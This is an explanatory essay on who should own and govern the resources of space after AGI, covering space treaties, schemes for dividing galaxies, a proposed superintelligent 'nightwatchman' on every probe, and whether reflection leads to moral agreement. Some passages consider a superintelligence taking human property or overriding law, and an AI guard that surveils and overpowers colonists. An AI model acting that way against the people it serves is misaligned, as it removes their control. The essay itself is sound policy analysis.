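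Self-copying machines would expose a gap in the Outer Space Treaty. Article VIII lets owners keep whatever they land or construct on a celestial body. A company whose machines turned an asteroid into factories could not claim the asteroid, but it would own the factories, even if they eventually used up the whole asteroid. Supervising machines near other stars would also be difficult, because a message from even the nearest of these stars takes more than four years to arrive. Under Article XVI, any country can leave the treaty a year after giving notice.

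The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further by declaring the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and committing its parties to set up an international system for managing those resources when mining was about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, none of them a major space power, and Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024. Haqq-Misra reports that most scholars consider the agreement a failure. It also covers only the solar system.

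Several countries have passed laws that let companies own what they extract in space. The United States did so in 2015, Luxembourg in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. The American law disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body, and its supporters compare mining to fishing, since fishers can own their catch without owning the sea. The comparison is reasonable for a few tonnes of rock, but not if someone can remove an entire celestial body.

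The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners launched in 2020, take a similar position. They state that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory, and they allow temporary "safety zones" around operations. The Accords are not legally binding. More than 60 countries have signed them, but China and Russia have not.

As of late 2026, a United Nations working group is still drafting principles on space resources, with a mandate that runs until 2027. Its recommendations will not bind anyone unless countries turn them into law. Haqq-Misra thinks history makes any new space treaty unlikely to succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful and note that the last major one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. But nobody has yet been able to gain much by breaking it.

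### How long is there to decide?

When large-scale space settlement becomes possible depends mainly on when AGI arrives, because AGI could do most of the engineering. Forecasts made in 2026 differ by about two decades. In July, the typical forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which must pass harder tests, including one in robotics. In February 2025, the forecast for the general system was mid-2030, so it has moved about two years later even though AI has advanced quickly.

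*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. Its panel of experts gave a median of 2050, and forecasters with excellent track records gave 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring AI to outperform at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that recent test results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

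If dismantling Mercury began as soon as AGI arrived and took 31 years, it would finish in about 2063 on the Metaculus date and 2081 on the experts' date. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea came into force in 1994, 21 years after countries began negotiating it. If negotiations on a space treaty began in 2032, the Metaculus date, and the treaty took equally long, it would come into force in 2053, ten years before the dismantling finished. If AI-run factories needed one year instead of five to turn ore into mirrors, Mercury might be gone before the treaty came into force.

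## Who should get the resources of space, and under what rules?

Even a space treaty that came into force in time would be useless without good terms. Its negotiators would have to decide whether anyone should settle other stars, how much of space to leave alone, who gets the rest, what owners may not do there, and who would enforce those limits. It makes sense to take the questions in that order, since space that nobody will use does not need to be divided. But the negotiators would have to consider enforcement throughout, because a rule that nobody can enforce across light-years may have little effect.

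### Should anyone settle other stars?

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people should give up large-scale space settlement for the foreseeable future because it would make human extinction more likely. Anyone able to steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Colonies elsewhere in the solar system would become independent states with less and less in common with Earth, and they could bombard it. Freedom might not last long inside a sealed habitat, because whoever controls the air supply controls the residents. And a world government strong enough to keep the colonies in order could become a tyranny. Deudney would keep satellites, space science and arms control.

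A permanent ban on space expansion would also risk tyranny, because only a very powerful authority could stop every group that wanted to leave. The dangers Deudney describes depend on the colonies being close to Earth, so they count more against cities on Mars than against probes to other galaxies.

The philosopher Émile Torres argues in a 2018 article on space colonisation and suffering that distance between settlers would be dangerous. Settlers would change their bodies and beliefs until they were effectively different species. They would live too far apart to share a government or to tell whether their neighbours were peaceful. If each had weapons that could destroy whole worlds, each would have a reason to strike first. Torres expects this to produce constant war and enormous suffering, and concludes that people should put off settlement for as long as possible.

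Defence dominance would make much of this war pointless, but it would also protect a ruler who tortured his own population. If each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending up under such a ruler, about 20 of them would, and their neighbours could not stop the torture. People who think that happiness elsewhere can outweigh this suffering would still want to expand, but others would first need to know that settlers could prevent it.

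The philosopher James Schwartz gives a different reason for holding back. In *The Value of Science in Space Exploration* (2020), he argues that science is the best reason people have to go into space, and that mining and settlement should wait wherever they would spoil what scientists want to study. For example, settlers who brought microbes to Mars might make it impossible to find out whether Mars ever had life of its own. But this reason for waiting is temporary, because after scientists have studied a few million lifeless asteroids, they will learn little from keeping the next million intact.

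### How much should people leave alone?

The astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed in 2019 that people use no more than an eighth of the solar system's resources and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose a low limit because growth can use up the remainder quickly. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles about every 20 years. If its use of materials grew at the same rate, it would go from using an eighth of the solar system's resources to using all of them in three doublings, or about 60 years.

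In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and a region around it for humans and other life from Earth, and converting the rest of the reachable universe into whatever has the most moral value. They begin by imagining a genie that will grant one wish. The genie can do anything physics allows but cannot do moral reasoning, so people have to tell it what to aim for. If they asked for as much wellbeing as possible, it might kill them all and use their atoms to make something capable of more wellbeing. Some people think this would be right if the replacements were better. Others think the loss of humanity would be a catastrophe, or that no morality can demand that people bring about the deaths of everyone they love.

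Dividing the universe would give both sides nearly everything they want. If the whole Milky Way were protected, those who want to convert the universe would lose one galaxy in 20 billion. The expansion of space removes about four galaxies a year from reach, so they would lose as much by waiting three months.

The compromise works less well for people who want to preserve all of nature. They value stars and lifeless planets as products of natural processes, and some of them think it is parochial to judge other worlds by standards that developed on Earth. Baum and Owe reply that Earth is clearly worth more than any other known planet. They argue that because hardly anyone would want to turn Earth into a dead planet, it must be good to turn dead planets into Earths. If one accepts that life is what matters, this argument shows that living planets are worth more than dead ones, but not that nothing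 of value would be lost in the conversion or that people should convert almost every dead planet.

Baum and Owe describe their case as strong but not definitive, and they deliberately leave open what the rest of the universe should contain. If people settled that question badly, nearly all of space would be filled with the wrong thing. The protected region would also depend on the goodwill of neighbours who controlled billions of times more resources. A treaty that divided space this way would therefore leave the inhabitants of Earth permanently much weaker than whoever chose the goal for the rest of the universe.

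### Who should get the rest?

A first-come, first-served rule would lock in the power of whichever country or company had the most industry in space at the start, even though being good at building rockets is no evidence that a group would use a galaxy well. *Space races settling the universe fast*, a report from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, finds that when two groups race and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources completely pre-empts its rival. It also finds that an effective strategy is to expand slowly nearby first, then use the resources gained there to launch faster probes to distant places.

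Negotiators might prefer to give each country a share. The table shows roughly how many of the 20 billion galaxies each of four countries would receive under three formulas, using 2025 populations and economic output.

| Country | Equal share for every person | Equal share for every country | Share by economic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 850 million | 104 million | 5.2 billion |
| China | 3.5 billion | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
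| India | 3.6 billion | 104 million | 700 million |
| Tuvalu | 23,000 | 104 million | 11,000 |

Countries would disagree about the formula. If every country received the same amount, each citizen of Tuvalu would have about 11,000 galaxies, while every 14 Indians would share one. *Risks from bad space governance*, a post on the EA Forum, warns that a division that people consider unfair could cause political instability and make it harder for countries to cooperate against other dangers.

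Any division of space into national shares also makes the power of existing governments permanent. If the treaty let each government do as it liked within its share, it would protect any dictator who held power at the time of the division. He or his successors could eventually rule vastly more people than have ever lived, and no outsider would have the right to intervene. A treaty could reduce this danger by guaranteeing that anyone may leave. But that right is of little use to someone who has no ship and nowhere to go, so other owners would also have to accept the emigrants. Excluding dictatorships would be simpler, but they would then have no reason to sign, and those powerful enough would take whatever resources they could.

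Equal shares for individuals would avoid this problem. Each of the world's 8.2 billion people would get about 2.4 galaxies. But everyone alive on the day of the division would gain permanent power, and people born later would depend on what their parents or neighbours chose to give them.

The treaty would also have to define who counts as a person. If digital people received shares, one could copy herself a million times just before the division and collect more than two million galaxies. The negotiators could count all her copies as one person. That would be reasonable while the copies were new, but after a thousand years apart they might have little in common.

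An auction would favour the rich. If the world's private wealth is about $500 trillion and buyers spent 1% of it on galaxies, the average price would be $250 per galaxy. A billionaire who spent everything could buy four million. If the organisers shared the proceeds equally, everyone would receive about $610. The auction would give permanent power to whoever was rich at the time, at prices set before anyone knew how galaxies could be used. Very low prices would also make the buyers' claims less secure, because a later government might well decide that the sale had been absurd and cancel it.

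### Tradable galaxies in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a long scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, combines equal shares with a market. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China put nearly all advanced computer chips under joint inspection and delay creating superintelligence until 2040. The new superintelligences then solve whatever philosophical problems they can and help governments plan humanity's future in space.

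*Plan A* discusses the ownership of galaxies in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who did some of the writing for *Plan A*, this material was kept out of the main text because of worries that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too weird.

According to critics of the epilogue, governments in the scenario distribute claims on space widely and let people trade them for property on Earth. The rich buy up other people's galaxies, so ownership of the universe permanently reflects the distribution of wealth just before AGI. The epilogue presents this as tolerable because even the poorest people would be rich by 2026 standards.

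The critics compare this with what happened in Russia after communism. In 1992, the government began giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few men controlled much of the country's industry. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the largest fortunes came from a later scheme in which the government handed over major companies in return for loans. Many Russians also sold because they badly needed money, whereas in *AI 2040*, as Astral Codex Ten reports, everyone receives an income of $1.6 million a year by 2035, so few people would have to sell a galaxy to cover their living expenses.

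How concentrated ownership became would depend on the price people asked for their claims. Suppose rich buyers again had $5 trillion to spend. They could buy all of space if everyone was willing to sell at $250 a galaxy, but only 1% of it if owners held out for $25,000. One option in the supplement is to make people wait before they can sell, which would give them time to learn what their claims were worth.

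### Would permanent inequality matter if everyone were rich?

Critics argue that resources in space are unlike mansions or yachts. A person soon has as many rooms as she can use, but more energy could keep extending her life, or keep adding computing power to a digital mind. If so, the owner of 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one.

The stars of a single galaxy like ours release enough energy over their lives to supply one person with 10 kilowatts, about what the average American uses, for more than 10^40 years. Someone facing death after that long might still feel cheated that her neighbour would live 1,000 times longer, but few people today can have reliable intuitions about such a case. The loss from selling galaxies looks clearer to someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible, since she cannot fill the galaxies she sells with happy people.

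A more familiar problem is that rich people can use their wealth to influence laws, and then use those laws to become richer. Someone who owned a billion galaxies could probably find a way to take the galaxy of someone who owned only one. So the assurance that nobody would be poor depends on the largest owners continuing to respect everyone else's property, and the epilogue's market would increase those owners' holdings.

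The prospect of such a market could also do harm long before anyone reached another star. If people expect their wealth on the day AGI arrives to determine their share of the universe, they have a strong reason to get rich quickly, take reckless risks and oppose any safety rule that might delay them. The supplement warns of a version of this problem, in which people who expect a division based on bargaining power spend the critical years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risks.

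The epilogue includes a plan to reserve 10% of resources, or two billion galaxies, for people who behaved altruistically. If a million people qualified, each would receive 2,000 galaxies, about 900 times an ordinary person's share of the remainder. With a prize that large, people would put great effort into looking altruistic. The judges would have to separate sincere altruists from skilful imitators, and would gain enormous influence over the future. The reserve might still make selfishness a little less attractive, but people could acquire galaxies much more simply through the market.

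One alternative is to make the shares unsellable for a thousand years. Owners could use their galaxies but not sell, lease or borrow against them. Many countries already forbid people to sell their kidneys, and nobody can legally sell themselves into slavery. These limits would stop the rich from buying up the universe but take nothing away from them, so they might be easier to agree on than redistribution.

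Bans on trading space resources would also block exchanges that left everyone better off. Someone who cared only about Earth might gladly give up two distant galaxies for a forest near her home. Later generations might find the ban foolish but be unable to repeal it. A treaty could allow people to swap galaxies for other galaxies but not for money or property on Earth, which would permit some useful exchanges while preventing people from using existing wealth to buy galaxies. People would still look for ways around it, such as promising to vote for a buyer's policies in return for a secret payment.

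### Dividing space a little at a time

The supplement also considers giving out 10% of resources now, another 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium. Most of space would stay unowned while people learned more about it, and they could correct the mistakes of one round before the next. For example, a government that later recognised digital people could include them in the second round.

Little would be lost in the early rounds, since the expansion of the universe puts only about 4,000 galaxies out of reach in a thousand years. But if each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the tenth and last round would come after ten billion years, when most of the galaxies now within reach would be unreachable.

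Critics of the epilogue have suggested distributing space in stages, by distance, instead. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth now, and later generations would hold a new contest or vote for each further layer of the same thickness. The first round would distribute only about 10 million stars, less than a hundredth of a percent of those in the Milky Way. But the reachable universe contains about 16 million such layers, which would take 1.6 billion years to distribute at one round a century. Making the outer layers thicker would solve this, but each round would then settle more at once.

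Dividing space in stages gives less permanent power to people alive today than any of the other rules, as long as the later rounds take place. Whoever receives the first 10% would have a century's head start in industry and weapons, and might want the rest for themselves. The organisers could compensate by giving latecomers more in the second round, but the early owners would then have even more reason to prevent that round.

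Someone must also guard the unclaimed galaxies until the round in which they are allocated. If no probes went there before then, a cheat could easily take them. Caretaker probes could go ahead and hold the galaxies in trust, but then whoever controlled the probes could take them all.

### Would a superintelligence respect anyone's claim?

Some critics think discussing who should own galaxies is a waste of time, because property rights will not survive superintelligence. A property right is an entry in a government's records, and it matters only because somebody will use force to uphold it. The Aztecs owned gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. A superintelligence stronger than every government could take our property in the same way. If it respected contracts to the letter, it could still persuade people to sign everything away. Many AI systems might agree to respect one another's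 property but not ours, just as humans ignore the territory that dogs mark. Even an AI that cared about people would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was switched on.

*Dos Capital* applies similar doubts to the idea that patient investors will end up owning galaxies. Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly all income will go to the machines' owners. *Dos Capital* replies that for investors to end up with galaxies, they would also have to make sensible decisions in a world full of minds much cleverer than their own, governments would have to refrain indefinitely from redistributing much wealth, and everyone would have to respect private property forever, however much of it one person owned.

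These critics are probably right that people who hoard company shares today in the hope of owning galaxies rely on several doubtful assumptions. But property rights could survive if engineers built AI that followed its instructions, including an instruction to obey the law. The officials and executives in charge would mostly be rich themselves and might have little time to design a new economic system, so they could easily carry the old one into space. *AI 2040* assumes that engineers succeed in building such AI, since nobody in it builds superintelligence until researchers are confident they can make it safe.

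The objection also gives little reason to prefer one rule over another. If superintelligence ignores human law, equal shares and auctions will both fail. The choice between them matters only if superintelligence obeys the law, but in that case it matters a great deal. In a free market, though, people who thought their claims were worthless would sell them for almost nothing, so if the claims turned out to be valid, the people who had been most confident in them would own most of the universe.

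### What should the rules forbid?

Owners might do terrible things with their galaxies even if they acquired them fairly. *AI 2040* proposes banning slavery and torture everywhere. Its supplement acknowledges that a superintelligence might have to think hard about what these bans cover. The superintelligence would have to work out which experiences are bad for the being that has them, and whether to allow a bad experience that is a necessary part of a very good life.

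A reader of the scenario asked why the delegates should stop there. If their AI advisers can settle what torture is, they could presumably also work out what the best future would look like, and the delegates could negotiate the treaty afterwards. The authors largely agreed. They said that people should mostly leave such questions to the AIs by that point, and that they had described particular rules to show concretely what a solution might look like. They also agreed that AI systems may not become good at philosophy by default, in which case the delegates could make a permanent treaty on the advice of systems that were brilliant at engineering but poor at philosophy.

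*Carving up the future*, another post on the EA Forum, suggests starting now to draft a list of things that nearly everyone wants to rule out. Its examples are immortal sadistic dictators, forcing people to live forever against their will, a single stagnant culture everywhere, and designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering. The post argues that negotiators in a crisis will have little time and may borrow whatever text already exists. The first Geneva Convention, for instance, began with a Swiss businessman who saw the aftermath of a battle and wrote a book proposing how to help the wounded.

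Some of these rules would be easier to apply than others. It is fairly clear when someone is forcing a person to stay alive, but people could disagree about whether a culture is stagnant. The ban on minds that lie about their suffering may be the most useful, because every rule against cruelty depends on it. An inspector visiting a distant colony might have no way to discover that a trillion digital workers were in pain except by asking them.

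### A nightwatchman for every colony

Some people hope settlers will be free from all such rules. The investor Peter Thiel has written that outer space offers a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls the result galactic anarchy and argues that nobody should allow it.

On Earth, governments usually wait for someone to break the law and then punish them. This would not work between galaxies. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so people here would learn of a massacre there about 2.5 million years after it happened, and their response would take at least as long again to arrive. In a note, Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive.

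Forethought is concerned about harms that one badly governed star system could cause even if nobody could conquer anyone else. Its inhabitants might start a wasteful race for unclaimed resources, which would favour groups that care only about expansion. They might create suffering on an enormous scale, or do something that destroyed everyone. Physicists cannot rule out that empty space is only temporarily stable. If somebody triggered its collapse, the destruction would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that deliberately triggering this collapse is possible.

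The number of settled galaxies affects these harms differently. With billions of independent galaxies, even a very small chance of extreme cruelty in each makes it nearly certain to occur somewhere. The risk of a collapse of space depends mainly on whether physics allows one, since no number of settled galaxies could cause an impossible event. If physics does allow it, some civilisation will probably cause it eventually unless something stops them all.

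The proposed remedy comes from the space supplement to *AI 2040*, which mentions it in passing. Its name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used "nightwatchman state" for a government that protects people from violence and theft, enforces contracts and does nothing else. In Forethought's version, it would work as follows:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent nightwatchman. Slow probes, and those unable to copy themselves, might be exempt.
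2. When the probe builds a colony, the nightwatchman makes sure that it can always overpower everyone there. It keeps watch on heavy industry and on any new superintelligence that the colonists create.
3. It stops any further probe from leaving unless the probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and obeys the rules against racing.
4. It checks how the colonists use computing power and other resources, and prevents anything on a short list of prohibited acts. In all other matters, the colonists govern themselves.
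5. It changes its rules when a legitimate authority tells it to, for example after a vote by everyone.

The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between distant star systems, whose inhabitants would otherwise have little reason to trust each other, and perhaps collect taxes for shared projects.

The essay acknowledges that this scheme is a lock-in event. If the list of prohibitions is too long and too hard to change, it could prevent moral progress everywhere. If it is too short or too easy to change, dangerous people will get around it or rewrite it. The essay suggests that the scheme may be close to the least lock-in that would prevent a catastrophe, and it calls for careful reflection before settling on a final list, even if this delays the first launches.

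Later votes are meant to correct mistakes in the founders' rules, but distance makes this much less helpful than it seems. A proposal sent from Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the votes would take as long to come back, and the result would take as long to go out again. The founders' rules would therefore apply there for at least 7.5 million years before a vote could change them, and messages from Earth would never reach the most distant colonies. This would give whoever writes the original rules more lasting power than any owner of galaxies. Local votes would be faster, but they would let a colony abolish the rules meant to restrain it, such as the rule against torture.

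### How reliable would it have to be?

There are about 10^22 stars within reach, so each nightwatchman would need a failure rate below 1 in 10^24 to keep the expected number of failures below 0.01. Storing the rules is the easy part, because the error correction that would preserve a permanent constitution would work here too. At the same error rate of 1 in 1,000, 19 copies are enough to keep the chance that most of them have a given digit wrong below 1 in 10^24.

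Extra copies don't protect against a design mistake, because every copy would contain it. If all nightwatchmen had the same hidden fault, every colony would be under a faulty system that nobody could overpower. Forethought suggests using several very different designs, but notes that this makes it more likely that at least one is faulty.

Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault. With a single design, the chance that all nightwatchmen fail together is 1%. With 100 designs, each guarding an equal share of the colonies, the chance that at least one design is faulty rises to 63%, but a fault in one would affect only 1% of colonies. Using many designs is much better if the danger is cruelty, because the other 99% of colonies would remain protected, but much worse if the danger is the collapse of space, because one unguarded colony might be enough to destroy them all.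 A single nightwatchman with one design cannot be the best protection against both dangers, though each colony could have several guards that had to agree before anyone did something potentially catastrophic.

The colonists would also live under permanent surveillance, because the nightwatchman would probably have to monitor every large industrial site. Some people would regard this as a loss of freedom even if the nightwatchman never interfered with them. Forethought suggests that it could switch itself off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect each other. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to others, and most of the people who will ever live might be born after that. But the victims of a cruel ruler would lose the nightwatchman's protection.

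Forethought's researchers would not trust any present government with such a system, because a government could use the same surveillance to find dissidents. They expect that engineers will eventually be able to prove that an AI system enforces a short list of rules and does nothing else. If such a proof is impossible, they say they would probably oppose the idea. The proof would have to come before the first fast probe left, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up with the settlers, or might be too weak to restrain them.

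## Would people who reflected for long enough come to agree?

The nightwatchman would change its rules if everyone voted for the change. A long reflection might give the voters thousands of years to prepare, but their views might also diverge over that time. The case for protecting deliberation therefore depends on whether each person would reach a definite answer and whether different people would reach the same one. If they would still disagree, a good outcome depends on whether they could strike a bargain.

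### Combining everyone's wishes

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is meant to address both questions. "Extrapolated volition" is his term for what a person would want with more knowledge and better thinking. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His extrapolated volition is to get box B. Under the proposal, an AI would apply the same idea to everything Fred wants, including things he wants only because he has never thought hard about them.

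Yudkowsky expected three difficulties. The AI might be unable to predict what Fred would conclude, which he called spread. Fred's wishes might still contradict each other, which he called muddle. Or the conclusion might be so far from Fred's present views that it would be very hard to explain to him, which he called distance.

"Coherent" means that the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. The strength and clarity of those wishes count as well as the number of people who share them. Yudkowsky thought that a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong, clear one among 10%. He also wanted it to be easier for people to block an action than to approve one. For example, the AI would end malaria if nearly everybody would want that, but it would probably not redesign human nature if a tenth of humanity would be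 horrified by the plan.

Doing nothing is a sensible default for the AI when the present situation is tolerable and likely to last. It works less well for the resources of space. If people's extrapolated wishes conflicted over who should have the distant galaxies, so the AI did nothing, the fastest settlers would take them.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to, which assumes they have reasonably definite wishes about how to reflect.

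### How one person could end in two places

Carlsmith examined this assumption in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, which are the values a person would hold with better information, clearer thinking and more reflection. His best guess had been that idealised values are the standard by which a person's present values can be mistaken, even if there are no moral facts. In his simplest case, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but does not know that it is an unconscious robot, and learning that one fact would be enough to correct him.

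Most cases are harder, because a person's values conflict with one another and no fact settles which should give way. Another of Carlsmith's examples is a man with three convictions:

1. It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
2. It is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no moral difference between the two cases.

He cannot consistently keep all three beliefs. Suppose he holds the first with a strength of 95 out of 100, the second with 70 and the third with 75. He is about to hear two arguments. One is that distance makes no difference to how much a child suffers, which adds 10 to his belief that the cases are alike. The other is that someone who gave money whenever a child needed it would have no life of his own, which adds 10 to his belief that buying the suit is fine. When he decides, he gives up his weakest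 belief, and afterwards he dismisses any argument for it.

| What he does | "Buying the suit is fine" | "The cases are alike" | What he gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears the argument about distance, then decides | 70 | 85 | Buying the suit |
| Hears the argument about having a life, then decides | 80 | 75 | The likeness of the cases |
| Hears both, then decides | 80 | 85 | Buying the suit |
| Hears both, but counts general principles at 90% of their strength | 80 | 76.5 | The likeness of the cases |

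The same man ends up either giving away his savings or believing that distance matters, depending on which argument he hears first. He makes no factual mistake either way. He could avoid the effect of order by hearing both arguments before deciding, but the result would then depend on how much weight he gave to general principles compared with judgements about particular cases, and neither argument establishes what that weight should be.

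The numbers are invented, but real people, including experts, are also sensitive to order. In a study published in 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers versions of a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. The order of the versions affected the philosophers' judgements no less than those of other academics, and making them pause to think first did not reduce the effect. This suggests that expertise alone won't remove the effect, but it doesn't show that the effect would last, because a few minutes with a questionnaire is very different from a thousand years of reflection.

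### Is there a correct way to reflect?

One suggestion is that the correct procedure is to give a person all the facts. Carlsmith points out that no human brain could hold them, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This giant shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something he has no concept for. It says the result is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a field of happy puppies instead, but the giant warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. He doesn't know whether the giant has seen something precious or its values have become alien to his own.

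Smaller changes raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic, but altruists who read it usually become egoists. An altruist who hears this might think the novel brainwashes people, but after reading it she would think it had given her insight. If there were an independent moral truth, she could at least ask which judgement was closer to it. Without one, she needs some other way to decide whether her ideal reflection should include reading the novel.

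Someone choosing how to reflect could rely on her present opinions about how to do it. But she may be as torn about that as about everything else, and some people would choose a procedure that protected their beliefs from all criticism. She could ask her idealised self which procedure to use, but she would first have to know how to idealise herself. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. It also isn't enough that people who go through a procedure end up approving of it, since a skilful brainwasher could leave his victims grateful.

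Carlsmith still sees a use for reflection. His possible idealised selves might disagree about a lot and still all agree that he shouldn't spend his life torturing cats. He recommends treating them as advisers, whom he can trust to varying degrees, and accepting that some choices create a person's values instead of revealing them.

If equally good ways of reflecting can lead to different conclusions, that weakens a common argument for waiting, which is that reflection can only help. If everyone's reflection leads to the same conclusions, the argument goes, people who refuse to reflect miss out, and if it doesn't, they lose nothing by reflecting. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that this is true only of people whose values are still unsettled. Someone with firm convictions might give up something she cares about for a conclusion that another equally good procedure would have reversed.

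Another reader suggests proceeding in small steps, with people approving each one before taking the next. They could begin by removing the threat of extinction and the most destructive conflicts, since almost anyone would trust their own judgement more in a safer world. This avoids handing the decision to a mind far beyond their understanding, though it becomes less helpful once the obvious improvements have been made.

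### What full agreement would require

Even if each person had a definite destination, people might have different ones. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would converge under reasonably good conditions, meaning that no catastrophe or early lock-in had already ruled out a very good future. For convergence alone to produce one, it would have to meet three conditions:

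- It is widespread, so that most people with power end up with the same view.
- It is accurate, so that the view they share is the correct one.
- It is motivating, so that they act on it.

The last condition requires people to want what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor because she cares about them may be admirable, but she doesn't meet this condition if she would carry on after learning that something else was better. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that all three conditions would hold, though they say a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected them to, even for a world dictator.

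People already agree that many things, such as health and wealth, are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both pay for hospitals today, but they would design very different beings if they could.

Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church approved of polygamy until 1890. That year, after a long campaign against it by the US government, the Church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

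Another reason for doubt is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After 10 metres they are still close together whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they may be far apart.

In a simple model, long reflection leads to rough agreement if the truth pulls people's views towards it even weakly, and to unlimited disagreement if nothing pulls on them. Two people start at the same point on a line of possible views, and each takes one step left or right at random for every argument they hear. After n arguments, the typical distance between them is √(2n), or about 14 steps after 100 arguments and 1,400 after a million. If the truth is at the starting point, and they also move 1% of the way back towards it before each step, the typical distance never grows beyond about 10 steps. Even this rough agreement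 may be too little if most of the future's possible value lies in a narrow range of outcomes.

The past spread of liberal values is weak evidence that reflection leads people to agree. Even if it was real progress, much of it happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and won others over. Others whose interests may matter cannot do this. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organise. Companies could design digital minds that never complain. And if it would be good to create more happy people, those who are never created cannot demand to exist.

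### Would better advisers or greater wealth help?

Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual errors and point out the bad reasoning that may account for much of today's disagreement. But people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, and ask only how to get what they already want. They might also reject good advice. A man buying his wife a birthday present might suspect that, after a million years of reflection, he would see no reason to favour her over a stranger, but he would probably buy the present anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the most common attitudes today would be to find the idea of such reflection confusing or senseless, to expect one's views to survive it, or to see one's fully reflective self as undesirably alien.

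Greater wealth is a different reason for hope, because most people's selfish wants are much easier to satisfy than their wish to do good. Suppose someone gets 100 × ln(x) + y units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on herself and y dollars on doing good. An extra dollar on herself adds about 100/x, and an extra dollar on doing good always adds 1, so she spends the first $100 on herself and gives away the rest. With $200 she gives half, and with $1 million she gives 99.99%. If she cared less about doing good, she would keep more for herself, but she would still give away nearly all her money once she was rich enough.

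The argument works for whichever desire fades slowest, and that need not be a wish to do good. Someone may want endless copies of himself, or more galaxies than his rival. Billionaires are a rough test, because they can already buy almost anything they want for themselves. Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year. A 5% return on their combined wealth of $16 trillion would be $800 billion, so they give away only about 6% of what they could spend without becoming poorer.

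Even people who wanted to do good might not agree closely enough. Two utilitarians could both want as much happiness as possible and still disagree about which experiences are happiest, or what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. If most possible experiences are far less valuable than the best ones, each might think the other had wasted nearly all the value that could have been created.

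### How to read lasting disagreement

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For them, lasting disagreement means that somebody is mistaken, and more reflection may reveal who. Anti-realists think two people could disagree forever without either being mistaken. They have no reason to expect people to come to agree, except perhaps because of shared human nature.

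Forethought argues that if moral realism is true, people are more likely to agree about morality but less likely to act on what they agree on. The true morality might seem bizarre to most people, who could accept it and then ignore it, as many do with their duty to give to charity. If believing a moral truth automatically motivated people to act on it, they might avoid learning it. On anti-realist views, a person's idealised values are closer to what she already cares about, so she is more likely to act on them, but other people are less likely to share them.

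MacAskill and Moorhouse think a common middle position, that humans would come to agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, is less plausible than it sounds. They doubt that human nature is specific enough to lead everyone to the same narrow set of views, so agreement would need a cause outside human nature, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view. Those arguments might also persuade aliens and AI systems.

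Philosophers spend much of their working lives on these questions and remain divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which about 1,800 philosophers answered, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. When asked about theories of what makes actions right, 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology (which emphasises duties and rules) and 31% consequentialism (which judges actions by their results). Some chose more than one theory.

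Most of these philosophers think there are moral truths, but they are split almost evenly over which general theory describes them. Anti-realists would expect this split. Realists can reply that a few thousand people with human brains have barely begun to study the question, and that physicists also disagreed before they had good instruments. The survey therefore does little to settle which side is right, but it is evidence that agreement will not come soon.

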